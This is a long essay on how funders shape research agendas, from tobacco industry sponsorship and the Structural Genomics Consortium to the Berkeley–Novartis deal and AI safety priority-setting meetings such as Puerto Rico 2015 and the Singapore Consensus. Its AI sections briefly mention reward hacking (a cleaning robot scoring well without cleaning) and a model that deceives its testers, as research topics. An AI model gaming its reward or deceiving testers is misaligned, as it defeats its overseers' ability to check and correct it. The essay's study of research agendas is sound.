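The settlement forbids the companies to recreate the council "or its function in any form", but that clause does not mention the center. In 2000 Philip Morris started an External Research Program with outside reviewers, a scientific advisory board and an anonymous internal committee that approved the grants. Bero reports that three of the program's six advisers had earlier ties to the center. *Tobacco in Australia*, a reference work on smoking, reports that the first round of projects favoured subjects likely to produce findings that suited the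 company. In 2006 Kessler's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* permanently barred the companies from helping to manage or control the council, the center or any successor.

### Sound studies of convenient questions

Bero reports no consistent link between industry sponsorship and poor methods, so peer reviewers may not catch biased research by checking its methods. In 1998 Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles on secondhand smoke. They scored each article's quality and recorded its year, its subject, whether it was peer reviewed and whether its author had ties to the tobacco industry. Of these factors, only industry ties predicted whether a review concluded that secondhand smoke was harmless. The odds of that conclusion were about 90 times higher for authors with such ties.

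Those reviews at least addressed the danger, but a sponsor can also fund studies that leave its product out. Bero told the National Academies workshop that the center's peer-reviewed grants went to questions such as whether fumes from new carpets were harmful and whether an office plant improved the air. Such studies may be useful, but Bero calls them "distracting research" because they draw attention away from the sponsor's product even if every result is correct.

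The effect is easiest to see across a whole field. Suppose independent funders support 20 studies of what damages people's lungs indoors, and half of them concern tobacco. A cigarette company then pays for 30 excellent studies of carpets, mould and cooking fumes. Tobacco's share of the research falls from a half to a fifth, although nothing published is false. A legislator who asks for a summary will hear about a long list of pollutants, with smoke as one item. Peer review doesn't prevent this, because reviewers judge whether a study answers its question and rarely whether it should have asked a different one.

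The choice of comparison can have a similar effect within a single study. From 1996 the industry argued against restricting smoking in workplaces by citing the 16 Cities Study, which concluded that people breathed in less secondhand smoke at work than at home. In *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006) traced the study's origins through company papers and questioned whether its data supported that conclusion. Even perfect measurements would not have settled whether to restrict workplace smoking, because exposure can be lower at work than at home and still be harmful.

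### Evidence from other industries

Tobacco is an extreme case, and lawsuits have made it unusually visible. Alice Fabbri and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere in a 2018 review of 36 studies of how industry influences research agendas. The University of Sydney's summary, *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), reports that 19 of the studies found that companies favour lines of inquiry with a commercial use. Drug and device makers fund research on drugs and devices, and food companies fund research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, more than research on whole diets. Another seven studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries and found that companies built research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. The remaining ten asked researchers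 about their experience. Industry funding was associated with a shift towards applied work, though researchers' opinions on whether industry should shape agendas tended to depend on whether they accepted such funding.

The 19 studies show that industries prefer to fund research on their own products, which Bero, who co-wrote the review, called "self-evident." It is harder to tell whether the money adds to what academics would have studied anyway or replaces it, and comparing topics by sponsor can't answer that question.

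Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, tried to explain how the influence works. They coded 68 texts on eight industries, from tobacco and fossil fuels to gambling, and sorted what companies did into five broad strategies:

- They shape which studies researchers carry out and publish. This includes funding "safe" research, which may be methodologically sound but whose focus guarantees an outcome the company can live with.
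- They shape how people interpret studies, for instance by attacking unwelcome ones.
- They spread favourable findings through front groups, conferences and the press, and keep unfavourable ones from view.
- They press governments to adopt rules of evidence that suit them.
- They build trust in industry as a scientific partner, or hide its involvement where its name would do harm.

In the model, these strategies increase the volume, credibility, reach and use of favourable science and reduce all four for unfavourable science. This makes the public less sure about a product's harms, makes companies' preferred remedies look more attractive, and gives the companies a place in scientific debate. These effects lead to weaker regulation, fewer lawsuits and higher sales.

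The fourth strategy can be quite technical. For example, tobacco companies promoted a rule that regulators should disregard any study that found a relative risk of two or less, meaning that exposure at most doubled the risk. The relative risk from secondhand smoke is about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so the rule would have excluded studies that found these effects. It would also have excluded both of the air-pollution studies that the Health Effects Institute reanalysed.

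All eight industries funded "safe" research. The tobacco industry used all 19 of the model's narrower strategies and gambling companies used ten, but Legg and colleagues caution that lawsuits have exposed far more of the tobacco industry's documents. They also selected later texts to fill gaps in their scheme. The model is therefore a good catalogue of what companies have done, but it provides little evidence of how often they do it. An activity's presence on the list is also not enough to identify capture. For example, the list includes obtaining and reanalysing another team's raw data as a tactic against unwelcome findings, but the Health Effects Institute did this and upheld the findings that industry had attacked. The difference was in who chose the analysts and who could stop them from publishing.

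In *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021) describe conflicting evidence. Some studies found that work with industry tilts academic agendas towards private needs, while others found no significant skew from the commercialization of research. The second finding is plausible because a chemist who already wanted to work on a drug target may find a company to pay for it.

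Testoni and colleagues objected that research on both sides relied on case studies or on asking the people involved, who may not notice an influence on their own choices. It also counted only direct ties, although a university that works closely with a company may pass the company's priorities on to other universities. Testoni's team therefore analysed 95,415 papers published between 1999 and 2018 in the 30 biomedical journals with the highest impact factors, mapping which institutions published together and which phrases came up most often. Roche, Merck, Novartis, AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline were all among the 200 most prominent institutions in the first decade. About 40 per cent of the most frequent phrases came from molecular biology and 15 per cent concerned cancer, while about 1 per cent concerned the pathogens and carriers behind recent epidemics.

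They concluded that drug companies help set the agenda. Their maps of shared authorship show companies at the centre of the field, but not whether the companies led academics to molecular biology or followed them there because that was where the discoveries were. Neither side of this dispute has a good estimate of what academics would have studied without the companies. The tobacco industry's papers are more persuasive because they record what the sponsors were trying to do, and few other industries have had to publish anything like them.

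### Technology companies and tobacco companies

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued that large technology companies use academic funding for four purposes that also served tobacco companies: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions, to affect which questions individual scientists pursue, and to find academics receptive to their views. They compared the two industries' conduct and did not claim that their products were equally harmful.

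The last of the four purposes closely resembles Pepples's search for witnesses. But Pepples wrote his purpose down, while Abdalla and Abdalla had to rely largely on public evidence such as funding records and company statements. This evidence can show that technology companies are in a position to influence academics. It is much weaker evidence of whether they intend to, and it can't distinguish a grant meant to buy goodwill from one meant to pay for research the company needs.

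The comparison is also imperfect because tobacco companies denied the main danger of their product and hid their own evidence of it, while AI companies have publicized some of the worst things their products might do. Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany in 1970 and did not publish the laboratory's findings that smoke from a burning cigarette's tip is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The companies also publish reports on new models that include failures in safety tests.

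Critics reply that a frightening danger can be good for business. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source software. Strict licensing would cost small rivals more than it would cost these companies. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel had already coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. A warning that a product could overpower humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. On this view, research on extinction could also draw attention away from present complaints, such as biased decisions or the use of writers' work without payment, as research on carpets drew attention away from cigarette smoke.

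This argument has some merit, but if denying a danger and admitting it both count as signs of capture, no behaviour could ever clear a company. The carpet analogy is also imperfect, because the center funded research on hazards caused by other people's products, while AI companies are warning about their own, and those warnings can be true even if they are convenient for the companies.

The criticism can be tested by looking at which questions company-backed programmes fund. Legg and colleagues count research as "safe" if it presents the industry as part of the solution or promotes remedies that do little damage to sales. Work on making a model more obedient could fit that description, since customers also want obedient models. Work on whether a company should delay a release, or on how competition affects its safety decisions, fits much less well. The tobacco comparison is much weaker if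 the programmes regularly fund outsiders to study such questions and let them publish, but it remains a serious worry if they fund only the first kind of work, even if every paper is sound.

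## The Structural Genomics Consortium and the Berkeley–Novartis agreement

Drug companies in the Structural Genomics Consortium help choose its research questions by listing proteins they want studied, but none of them gets special rights to the results. In 1998 Novartis made nearly the opposite agreement with a plant biology department at the University of California, Berkeley. Professors proposed their own projects, and the company got first chance to license many of the discoveries. Control over the questions and control over the results usually go together. These two cases separate them, so they help show which does more damage to trust.

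### Proteins without patents

Most medicines work by binding to a protein, and a chemist who knows the protein's three-dimensional shape can design a molecule to fit it. According to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists*, knowing a protein's structure can speed up the discovery of a medicine by 18 months or more, but determining a new structure can cost as much as a million dollars.

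Aled Edwards, the consortium's chief executive, described its early history in a 2014 interview with Donner, *A conversation with Aled Edwards*. Drug companies were working separately on protein structures, and scientists at GlaxoSmithKline suggested pooling the effort. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, was helping to build a synchrotron, a machine whose X-rays can reveal protein structures, and wanted research to develop around it. Together with Canadian funders, they put up $95 million, and the consortium opened in 2003 with laboratories in Oxford and Toronto.

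The consortium files no patents and releases its structures immediately. It also makes chemical probes, small molecules that bind to a particular protein and change its activity, so researchers can find out what the protein does. Edwards said that each probe cost more than $2 million to make and that the consortium gave it away.

In the consortium's 2020–2025 phase, a company could join for €5 million. It could then nominate proteins for study, work on joint probe projects, place its scientists in the laboratories, and put forward people for the scientific committees and the board. Nine drug companies were members, including Pfizer, Bayer and Takeda, alongside public and charitable funders. Several of the consortium's partners also belong to UIDP, an association of universities and companies. UIDP's *Open Science in Cross-Sector Partnerships* (2023) says that members of the consortium "can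 shape the research agenda".

Companies that don't join the consortium get the same structures for free. Edwards conceded that this free-rider objection had some truth, but replied that a dollar spent in the consortium bought at least ten times as much research as a dollar spent in-house. His ratio is part of a sales pitch, but sharing costs does save money. Pfizer's *International Structural Genomics Consortium Announces $48.9 MILLION in Additional Funding* reports that in 2011 four companies promised help worth more than $9 million in addition to cash, mostly from their medicinal chemists, and Edwards called access to those chemists "priceless".

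### Asking a question without telling rivals

Perkmann and Schildt (2015), in *Open data partnerships between firms and universities*, asked how a company can work with academics when every result becomes public. They identified two obstacles. A company that describes its research problem may tell competitors what it is working on, and academics may not care about the problem. Perkmann and Schildt built their explanation from the case of the Structural Genomics Consortium instead of starting with a hypothesis. They concluded that the consortium overcame both obstacles because it worked as a boundary organization.

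Mediated revealing let the consortium put problems to researchers without exposing any one company's plans to its competitors. Perkmann and Schildt called the other mechanism "enabling multiple goals." The same work could serve both a company's search for a drug and an academic's wish to publish, which made questions from industry more attractive to scientists.

Suppose a company suspects an enzyme helps tumours grow. If it asks a university laboratory for the enzyme's structure, the laboratory's staff learn of the company's interest and may tell others. The company instead nominates the enzyme to the consortium, where it joins a list of proteins that other funders want. The consortium's scientists make and purify the protein, then try to crystallise it. If crystals don't form, they can look for a small molecule that binds to the protein and stabilises it, which makes crystals more likely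 to form. They determine the structure with X-rays, and independent academics check its quality before it goes into the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive.

The company and its rivals now have the enzyme's structure. But the company already knows why it wanted the enzyme and may have chemists ready to start, and it can still patent a drug it designs from the structure. A university biologist can use the same structure to explain how a mutation causes disease, and publish the explanation. Companies that never nominated a protein can benefit too. One company outside the consortium took the consortium's probe for the protein WDR5 and adapted it for use in patients, and the drug maker Celgene invested in the work.

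The secrecy is probably imperfect. Members sit on committees together and can place scientists in the same laboratories, so they may learn or guess a good deal about each other's interests. The Structural Genomics Consortium's *Members & Technology Partners* page describes its partners as having no advance knowledge of results, which is hard to reconcile with joint projects in which company chemists help to make the probe. But a hint to eight other members harms a company less than an announcement to the whole industry, and a few weeks' advance notice of results is worth much less than a patent.

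Perkmann and Schildt studied one consortium that succeeded. Their study is good evidence that the two mechanisms can work, but it can't show how often they do or whether the companies would have joined without them.

### Output and the turn to AI

The founding funders asked for 350 human protein structures by mid-2007, all from a list they supplied, and Edwards reported 465. If all $95 million was spent on structures, each cost about $200,000. In the next phase, which ran until 2011, the target was 650 structures and the consortium produced 692.

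Later totals are harder to compare. Pfizer's announcement gave more than 1,300 structures by 2011, but *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships* gives 1,195 for 2013, along with 17 probes and compound tools and 98 antibodies. The counting methods may have differed, since researchers can solve several structures of the same protein. In June 2026 the Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) reported more than 4,000 structures, more than 200 new probes and over 100 peer-reviewed papers a year, a quarter of them in collaboration with industry.

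RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* found that investors valued the research as reliable and highly reproducible, and that many saw the consortium as a way to reduce the risk of entering a new area of science. The consortium commissioned the evaluation, and investors tend to speak well of what they have chosen to fund. However, outsiders can test whether the research is reproducible, because anyone can download the structures or order the materials.

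The consortium's main work in 2026 is producing data for AI models. With Pfizer, it leads LIGAND-AI, a five-year project with 18 partners and more than €60 million in funding (Structural Genomics Consortium, *IHI Project LIGAND-AI Launches to Advance Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Drug Discovery*, 2026). The partners will test which molecules bind to thousands of proteins, publish all the data and use it to train models that predict new matches. Under a related scheme, any scientist can send in a purified protein for testing and receive the confirmed matches, on condition that the data become public. Someone without €5 million can therefore put a protein on the agenda, if they can make it. The consortium has also been opening new sites, in Melbourne in September and in Leicester in November, according to its press page. The Leicester laboratory will test whether AI-designed molecules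 bind to the right protein in living cells.

Of the nine companies in the Structural Genomics Consortium's previous phase, only Pfizer and Janssen are among the six funding members it now lists. GlaxoSmithKline and Wellcome, which helped to found it, are no longer members. The consortium has survived their departure, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment could not survive losing one party's support. However, all six members are companies, and the remaining public and charitable money comes through grants.

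That matters because Edwards had given reasons for having both kinds of funder. He thought public involvement assured collaborators that the work served the public, and he was sure that many scientists would refuse to work with a body funded only by drug companies. He also thought that without the companies, the consortium would slow down and pursue whatever was most fascinating. Public grants can still give collaborators some of that assurance, but a grant-maker usually judges one project at a time, whereas a funder on the board can object to the choice of proteins every year.

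### What the list costs academics

Edwards recalled that, early on, some academics regarded the consortium as a factory that took money away from real science, and some thought it was doing industry's work at public expense.

Scientists at the consortium give up the most freedom. The consortium hires its own investigators instead of bringing together professors with their own aims, and it can choose projects without a consensus among researchers. Edwards said that if it misses its objectives, "people lose their jobs". A professor who notices something odd about a protein can spend three years on it, while an investigator with a target to meet has good reason to move on to the next protein. Some of those oddities may have been worth three years of study, but a count of structures does not include the discoveries missed. Universities give up less, though the consortium does not let its grants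 pay for overheads such as buildings and administration.

Academics elsewhere can ignore the list, and it may have broadened their field. According to Edwards, the consortium works mostly on proteins that ordinary grants neglect, since the popular ones already attract huge investment. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, which argues for the consortium's approach, makes the same claim and adds that public and private funders could share risks that none could bear alone. If this is right, the companies' influence corrected a bias in academic funding, which is some evidence against the suspicion that industry draws biomedical research towards a few crowded topics.

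Research on understudied proteins does not necessarily help neglected patients. The Structural Genomics Consortium's form for public nominations of proteins, *Public Nomination of targets for SGC*, covered neuropsychiatry, metabolic and rare diseases, cancer, and inflammation. It did not cover infectious disease, although the consortium has worked on malaria in a separate programme. Edwards admitted that a dozen top scientists with the same money would also have published good papers. He thought the real gain was the free tools, which professors get little credit for making.

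### Novartis at Berkeley

Novartis's research foundation was one of the consortium's funders by 2011, but the company had earlier dealt with academics directly. *Novartis - UC Berkeley Research Collaboration* (Eaton, 2004) recounts that Berkeley launched an auction in April 1998 to find a corporate partner in plant genomics, and that Novartis was the finalist. The parties made the agreement official that November at a press conference where protesters threw pies. IATP's *The Contract & The Code* reports that all but two members of the Department of Plant and Microbial Biology signed, and that neither of the two was doing laboratory research.

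Novartis promised $25 million over five years. Berkeley kept the patents and royalties, and Novartis got first rights to license 30 to 40 per cent of the discoveries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spotlight*. The researchers also wanted the company's information, including unpublished plant gene sequences. The deal resembled an AI company's offer of model access in that researchers could not simply have bought the same thing elsewhere.

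Novartis held two of the five seats on the committee that decided which projects to fund. Guillermo Mayer, an aide to a California state senator, told the Daily Bruin (2000) that such a committee was very unlikely to support research that questioned one of the company's genetically engineered products. Novartis could not block a project with only two votes, but a researcher who expected opposition might never have proposed such research.

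Novartis could also review the work of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers before publication. Berkeley had not consulted the students about this, and Kreeger's *University Bargains with Students' Rights* describes their lasting anger and confusion. Yet many said that Novartis had not interfered with their publications or slowed their work. By the end, the company had looked at about 375 abstracts and was discussing a licence for one discovery.

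Berkeley's academic senate paid for an outside review of the agreement, led by Lawrence Busch, a sociologist at Michigan State University. The review found little sign that the money had redirected research across the campus. Two Berkeley scientists who criticized the deal acknowledged the review's conclusion that the direct impacts on the university were minimal (Gutierrez and Altieri (2004), in *Reflections on the Berkeley-Novartis report*). But according to a news report on CropChoice, the reviewers called the agreement "outside the mainstream" of research contracts with industry and saw "little rationale for repeating the approach".

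The agreement damaged Berkeley's reputation and its decision-making. Busch said it had created the impression that the department was "on the dole" and biased towards its funder, according to GMWatch's *Berkeley Novartis deal gets thumbs down from peer reviewers* (2004). The reviewers' most serious finding concerned Ignacio Chapela, an assistant professor who had spoken out against the agreement and whom Berkeley refused tenure in 2003. They took no position on whether he deserved tenure, but concluded that there was "little doubt" that the relationship with Novartis had been a factor in the refusal (the passage also appears on CropChoice). Chapela's supporters noted that a professor closely involved in the contract had sat on the final committee. Under a new chancellor and the threat of a lawsuit, Berkeley appointed another committee and gave him tenure (GMWatch's *Biotech deal still clouds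 tenure* (2005)).

| | Structural Genomics Consortium | Berkeley–Novartis agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Several rival companies, with public and charitable funders | One company |
| Who picks the questions | Members nominate proteins | Professors propose projects, and a committee with two company seats out of five chooses |
| Who can use the results | Anyone, at once | Novartis has first rights to license a share of the discoveries |
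| Who sees results early | In principle, no member | Novartis reviews work before publication |
| If a company leaves | Other members carry on | The programme loses its only sponsor |

Berkeley's professors had more say over their research questions than the consortium's scientists did, but they still looked less independent. Outsiders could see that one company stood to gain from the department's results, and that the people who answered to the company as grant-holders also judged their colleagues. A separate body with several sponsors would have removed the company's exclusive benefit and kept the contract further from the tenure committee. Berkeley made little use of this lesson. According to Consumer Watchdog, when its senate later endorsed a research institute to be funded by the oil company BP, it voted down an amendment to consider the review's recommendations.

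### From proteins to AI models

AI safety shares some of the conditions that made the consortium useful. Frontier AI companies also have problems they hesitate to describe to rivals, and they share some needs, such as better benchmarks and better methods for examining what happens inside a model. A consortium could develop these and give them away without favoring any company. Company mentors already propose projects in some AI fellowships, but under their own names, so competitors can see who is interested in what.

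The consortium had an easier subject, however, because publishing a protein's structure doesn't reduce any drug company's sales. If researchers show that a particular AI model deceives its testers, the developer may have to delay a release or explain itself to a regulator. An AI company would therefore be tempted to nominate problems that every model has, or that it expects to solve soon, and to leave out failures specific to its own products.

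Mediated revealing could make this worse. The public doesn't need to know which company wanted a protein, but it may badly need to know which company's model has a dangerous flaw. An intermediary could reasonably conceal who asked for a general method of detecting deception, but concealing which model had failed the test would be much harder to justify. Anonymity is also weaker in a small group. A company that sees an unfamiliar nomination has eight other members to suspect in a consortium of nine, but only two in a consortium of three.

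The consortium's scientists could make a protein themselves once they knew which one to study. AI safety researchers often need a model that only its developer holds, and the developer can refuse access after the project has started. Their results may also become outdated quickly, since a new model can have different faults, whereas a protein's structure stays the same. AI safety research also has no equivalent of a solved protein structure, which independent scientists can check and funders can count. A joint AI programme that set targets for the number of finished results might reward whatever is easiest to finish.

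An AI consortium could reserve part of its list for nominations from people outside the companies, as the Structural Genomics Consortium did with its public form. But outsiders could not nominate a failure that a company had never disclosed, whereas anyone can look up the human proteins and request one.

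## Meetings that set AI safety research priorities

AI safety has no equivalent of the Structural Genomics Consortium, to which companies can submit problems in confidence. Researchers have instead drawn up shared lists of problems at invitation-only meetings and in papers written jointly across several institutions. Like benchmarks, these lists are boundary objects. But a meeting lasts only a few days, with no accountability to anyone afterwards, and its influence depends largely on who chose the guests and who funded the research that followed.

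### Asilomar, 1975

The usual model for such meetings is a conference on recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different organisms. By the early 1970s some biologists feared that a common gut bacterium carrying foreign genes might resist antibiotics, make a toxin or cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until an international meeting could discuss them.

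*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs that meeting, held at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. Its main funder was the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which Fredrickson later directed. Berg asked for suggestions but chose the guests himself. About 90 Americans and about 60 people from 12 other countries came. Nearly all were scientists at universities or public institutes, and about half a dozen worked for companies or company institutes such as Merck's and Roche's. The organizers also brought in four lawyers, and 16 journalists who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

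On the last morning the participants agreed that most of the work should resume with safeguards, but that some experiments should wait. Four or five people voted against the final statement. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarizes the statement's two principles: scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and match it to the estimated risk. A day later an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

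The meeting also started new research. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist, led a session on designing organisms that could not survive outside a laboratory. Some of the scientists who studied phages, viruses that infect bacteria, worked late that night and had designed a safer phage on paper by morning. Brenner's idea was not completely new, but the phage design very likely resulted from the meeting.

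*CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the scientists at Asilomar narrowed the subject to the risks they knew best. They excluded ethics and biosecurity from the agenda and did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms, which later became the main issue in the dispute over genetically modified crops. The activist group Science for the People had told the conference in an open letter that biologists should not decide alone, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

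The organizers had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that they deliberately left out ethics and law because time was short and the applications were still speculative. Berg was aware of these subjects. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, he had put the benefits of genetic engineering on the programme of an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973, and was corresponding with a bioethicist about its moral problems. Berg and Singer's reply is reasonable for a four-day meeting about laboratory safety, but less convincing if, as Hurlbut (2025) argued in *Taking responsibility*, the conference's real legacy was its model of scientific self-regulation. Both sides agree that the scientists avoided restrictive national legislation, which Berg and Singer counted as a benefit and the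 critics regarded as one of the aims.

A fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 drew more than 300 people, including regulators, social scientists and artists, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Its organizers seem to have accepted that the guest list for the original meeting was too narrow.

### Puerto Rico and the 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce risks from powerful technologies, held its first AI conference in San Juan in January 2015. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists three supporters: the institute itself, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Tallinn had co-founded both organizations, so the three supporters were not fully independent of one another.

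The eleven members of the scientific organizing committee were six professors, the three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research and one person from Microsoft. Google already owned DeepMind, so four of the eleven worked for the same company. About 80 people attended, including AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics (Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review*). The organizers admitted no journalists, and participants needed permission to repeat what anyone had said.

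Attendees contributed to a list of research priorities. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the full list. Its short-term priorities covered economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The computer science priorities were verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (choosing the right specification), security and control. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible illustrates the problem of validity, because it can keep dumping out the same dirt and collecting it again. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the priorities.

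Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for research, saying that he agreed with the leading AI researchers who had called safety important. The Future of Life Institute (2015) limited the grants to academic and other nonprofit researchers and promised confidential peer review. The companies whose staff had helped to organize the meeting were therefore ineligible. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced that 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, would share about $7 million.

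Musk had capped his share of this round at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, added $1,186,000. It also gained a say in the selection when Dario Amodei, who advised it and later co-founded Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of them won grants. Open Philanthropy believed these proposals would have failed in the first round without him, so he may account for four of the 37 grants.

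### From research problems to principles

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) involved some of the same people as the meetings, though it did not come out of one. Amodei was one of its six authors, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of the others, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico. The 2015 grants were paying for a project that Christiano led, and they also supported a workshop that Steinhardt ran.

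The paper concentrated on accidents and chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists the five problems, which are easiest to explain with the paper's own example of a cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects:** the robot should not knock over a vase because the vase is in its way.
- **Reward hacking:** it should not find a way to score well without cleaning.
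- **Scalable oversight:** it should learn what people want even if they can check only a little of its work.
- **Safe exploration:** it should not try anything dangerous while it is learning.
- **Distributional shift:** it should behave sensibly in a building unlike the ones it trained in.

A doctoral student could start an experiment on any of these without a view about superintelligence, which probably helped the list to spread.

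The Future of Life Institute's next conference, in January 2017, was at Asilomar itself. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2017) called it a sequel to Puerto Rico and reported that all three of the Centre's founders had spoken or joined panels. The encyclopedia entry *Future of Life Institute* lists Musk, Yann LeCun (then head of AI research at Facebook), the Montreal professor Yoshua Bengio and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom among the guests. The participants produced 23 principles for developing AI. These are mostly general commitments, so they give researchers much less to work on than the lists of 2015 and 2016.

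FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, has run Alignment Workshops since 2023, often alongside a large machine learning conference. Researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits have met in cities including New Orleans, Vienna and Singapore, and FAR.AI publishes recordings of many talks. The workshops don't produce a joint list of priorities, so any influence they have comes through conversations and collaborations, which are much harder to trace than citations.

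### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government organized a larger exercise in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed a draft that became *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). All eight members of the planning committee were academics, including Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had both helped organize the Puerto Rico meeting. Staff of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority helped coordinate the writing. Eleven of the roughly 106 individual contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta or xAI. The rest came mainly from universities, government bodies and nonprofits, with some from smaller companies.

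The companies' part was larger than these numbers show, because the committee built its draft partly from existing research agendas, three of them written by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The draft also drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that Bengio chairs and 33 governments backed. Participants then commented on the draft in writing and in person until the text reflected "broad consensus".

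A second meeting, in May 2026, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries took part. The steering committee had grown to 14 members and now included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association that frontier AI companies set up. The contributors also included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, none of whom had been on the 2025 list.

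Both documents highlight "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rivals can share because it gives none of them much advantage. Aircraft makers share safety information for the same reason. Despite this focus, the 2026 document also calls for secure access for independent testers, and for ways to tell outside authorities about powerful systems that companies use only internally. Both burden companies, so a company that controlled the agenda would have had good reason to remove them.

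### What stayed on the lists

The table compares the priorities of 2015, the five problems of 2016 and the Singapore document of 2025.

| Topic | 2015 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a system the right goal | Validity | Side effects, reward hacking | Specification and validation |
| Checking that it meets its specification | Verification | Not one of the five problems | Verification |
| Human control of a running system | Control | Scalable oversight | Monitoring and intervention |
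| Unfamiliar conditions | Part of verification | Safe exploration, distributional shift | Part of building reliable systems |
| Protection from attackers | Security | Outside its scope | Part of building secure systems |
| Jobs and inequality | A main heading | Outside its scope | One impact to measure among several |
| Law and autonomous weapons | A main heading | Outside its scope | Excluded as policy research |
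| Tests for dangerous abilities | No separate heading | Not one of the five problems | A separate heading |
| Secure access for outside auditors | No separate heading | Not one of the five problems | A separate heading |

The engineering problems on the 2015 list still appear in the 2025 document, and both documents explain validity with the same question, "Did I build the right system?" Russell and Tegmark contributed to both, but the question is also standard in systems engineering, so its reuse doesn't show that anyone learned it from the 2015 list.

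The 2015 priorities included law and economics as fields of research, with questions about who should be liable for a self-driving car's accident and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work. The Singapore documents leave such questions out because they cover only technical research. That limit is legitimate, but it also lets companies avoid some of the questions most likely to lead to restrictions on them.

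Tests for dangerous abilities and access for auditors became prominent because the technology had changed. In 2015 nobody had a general-purpose model that might help an amateur make a weapon. By 2025 several companies had models powerful enough to raise that worry, and outsiders needed the companies' permission to examine them properly.

### Did the lists change the research?

The organizers of the Puerto Rico conference thought that they had changed the field. According to the Future of Life Institute's review of the year, relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand. The priorities document makes a more modest claim, describing its list as a "natural continuation" of earlier efforts, including a panel on AI's long-term future that the main American association of AI researchers had convened in 2008. Both chairs of that panel, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, were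 on the Puerto Rico committee, so the meeting may have gathered people who were already interested.

The grants provide a better test. Open Philanthropy reviewed the 37 projects about 18 months after they began and asked which would have happened anyway. Its answers are rough, and it avoided naming most projects:

- Nine looked promising and seemed unlikely to have happened without the programme.
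- Eight went to people or organizations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy thought they would have been somewhat likely to do similar work regardless.
- Six concerned policy and strategy, and at least some of these would probably have gone ahead too.

*New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) describes a $49,310 grant that paid for another year of AI Impacts' existing research on when machines might match human abilities. The grant did not add a new question to the AI safety research agenda.

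Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the programme it was reviewing, and staff of the Future of Life Institute read the review before publication. Daniel Dewey, who made many of the assessments, had co-written the priorities and helped to run the competition. These ties would tend to make the review generous, so its doubts deserve some weight. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers who describe their proposals as safety work and then carry on with what they were doing before. This is the main problem with using grant lists or paper counts as evidence, because relabelled work and new work look the same in them, including in the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme.

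The programme was also too small to redirect AI research by itself. The average project received about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy expected to be too little to fund one graduate student. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, was somewhat under-represented. Some strong applicants had withdrawn between rounds, possibly because the grants were too small to justify writing long proposals.

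The open letter may have influenced more researchers than the grants did. Partly because of the letter, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, who persuaded the foundation to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. A public funder that asks for safety research can influence academics who never applied to Musk's programme, though it is unknown how many of them changed direction.

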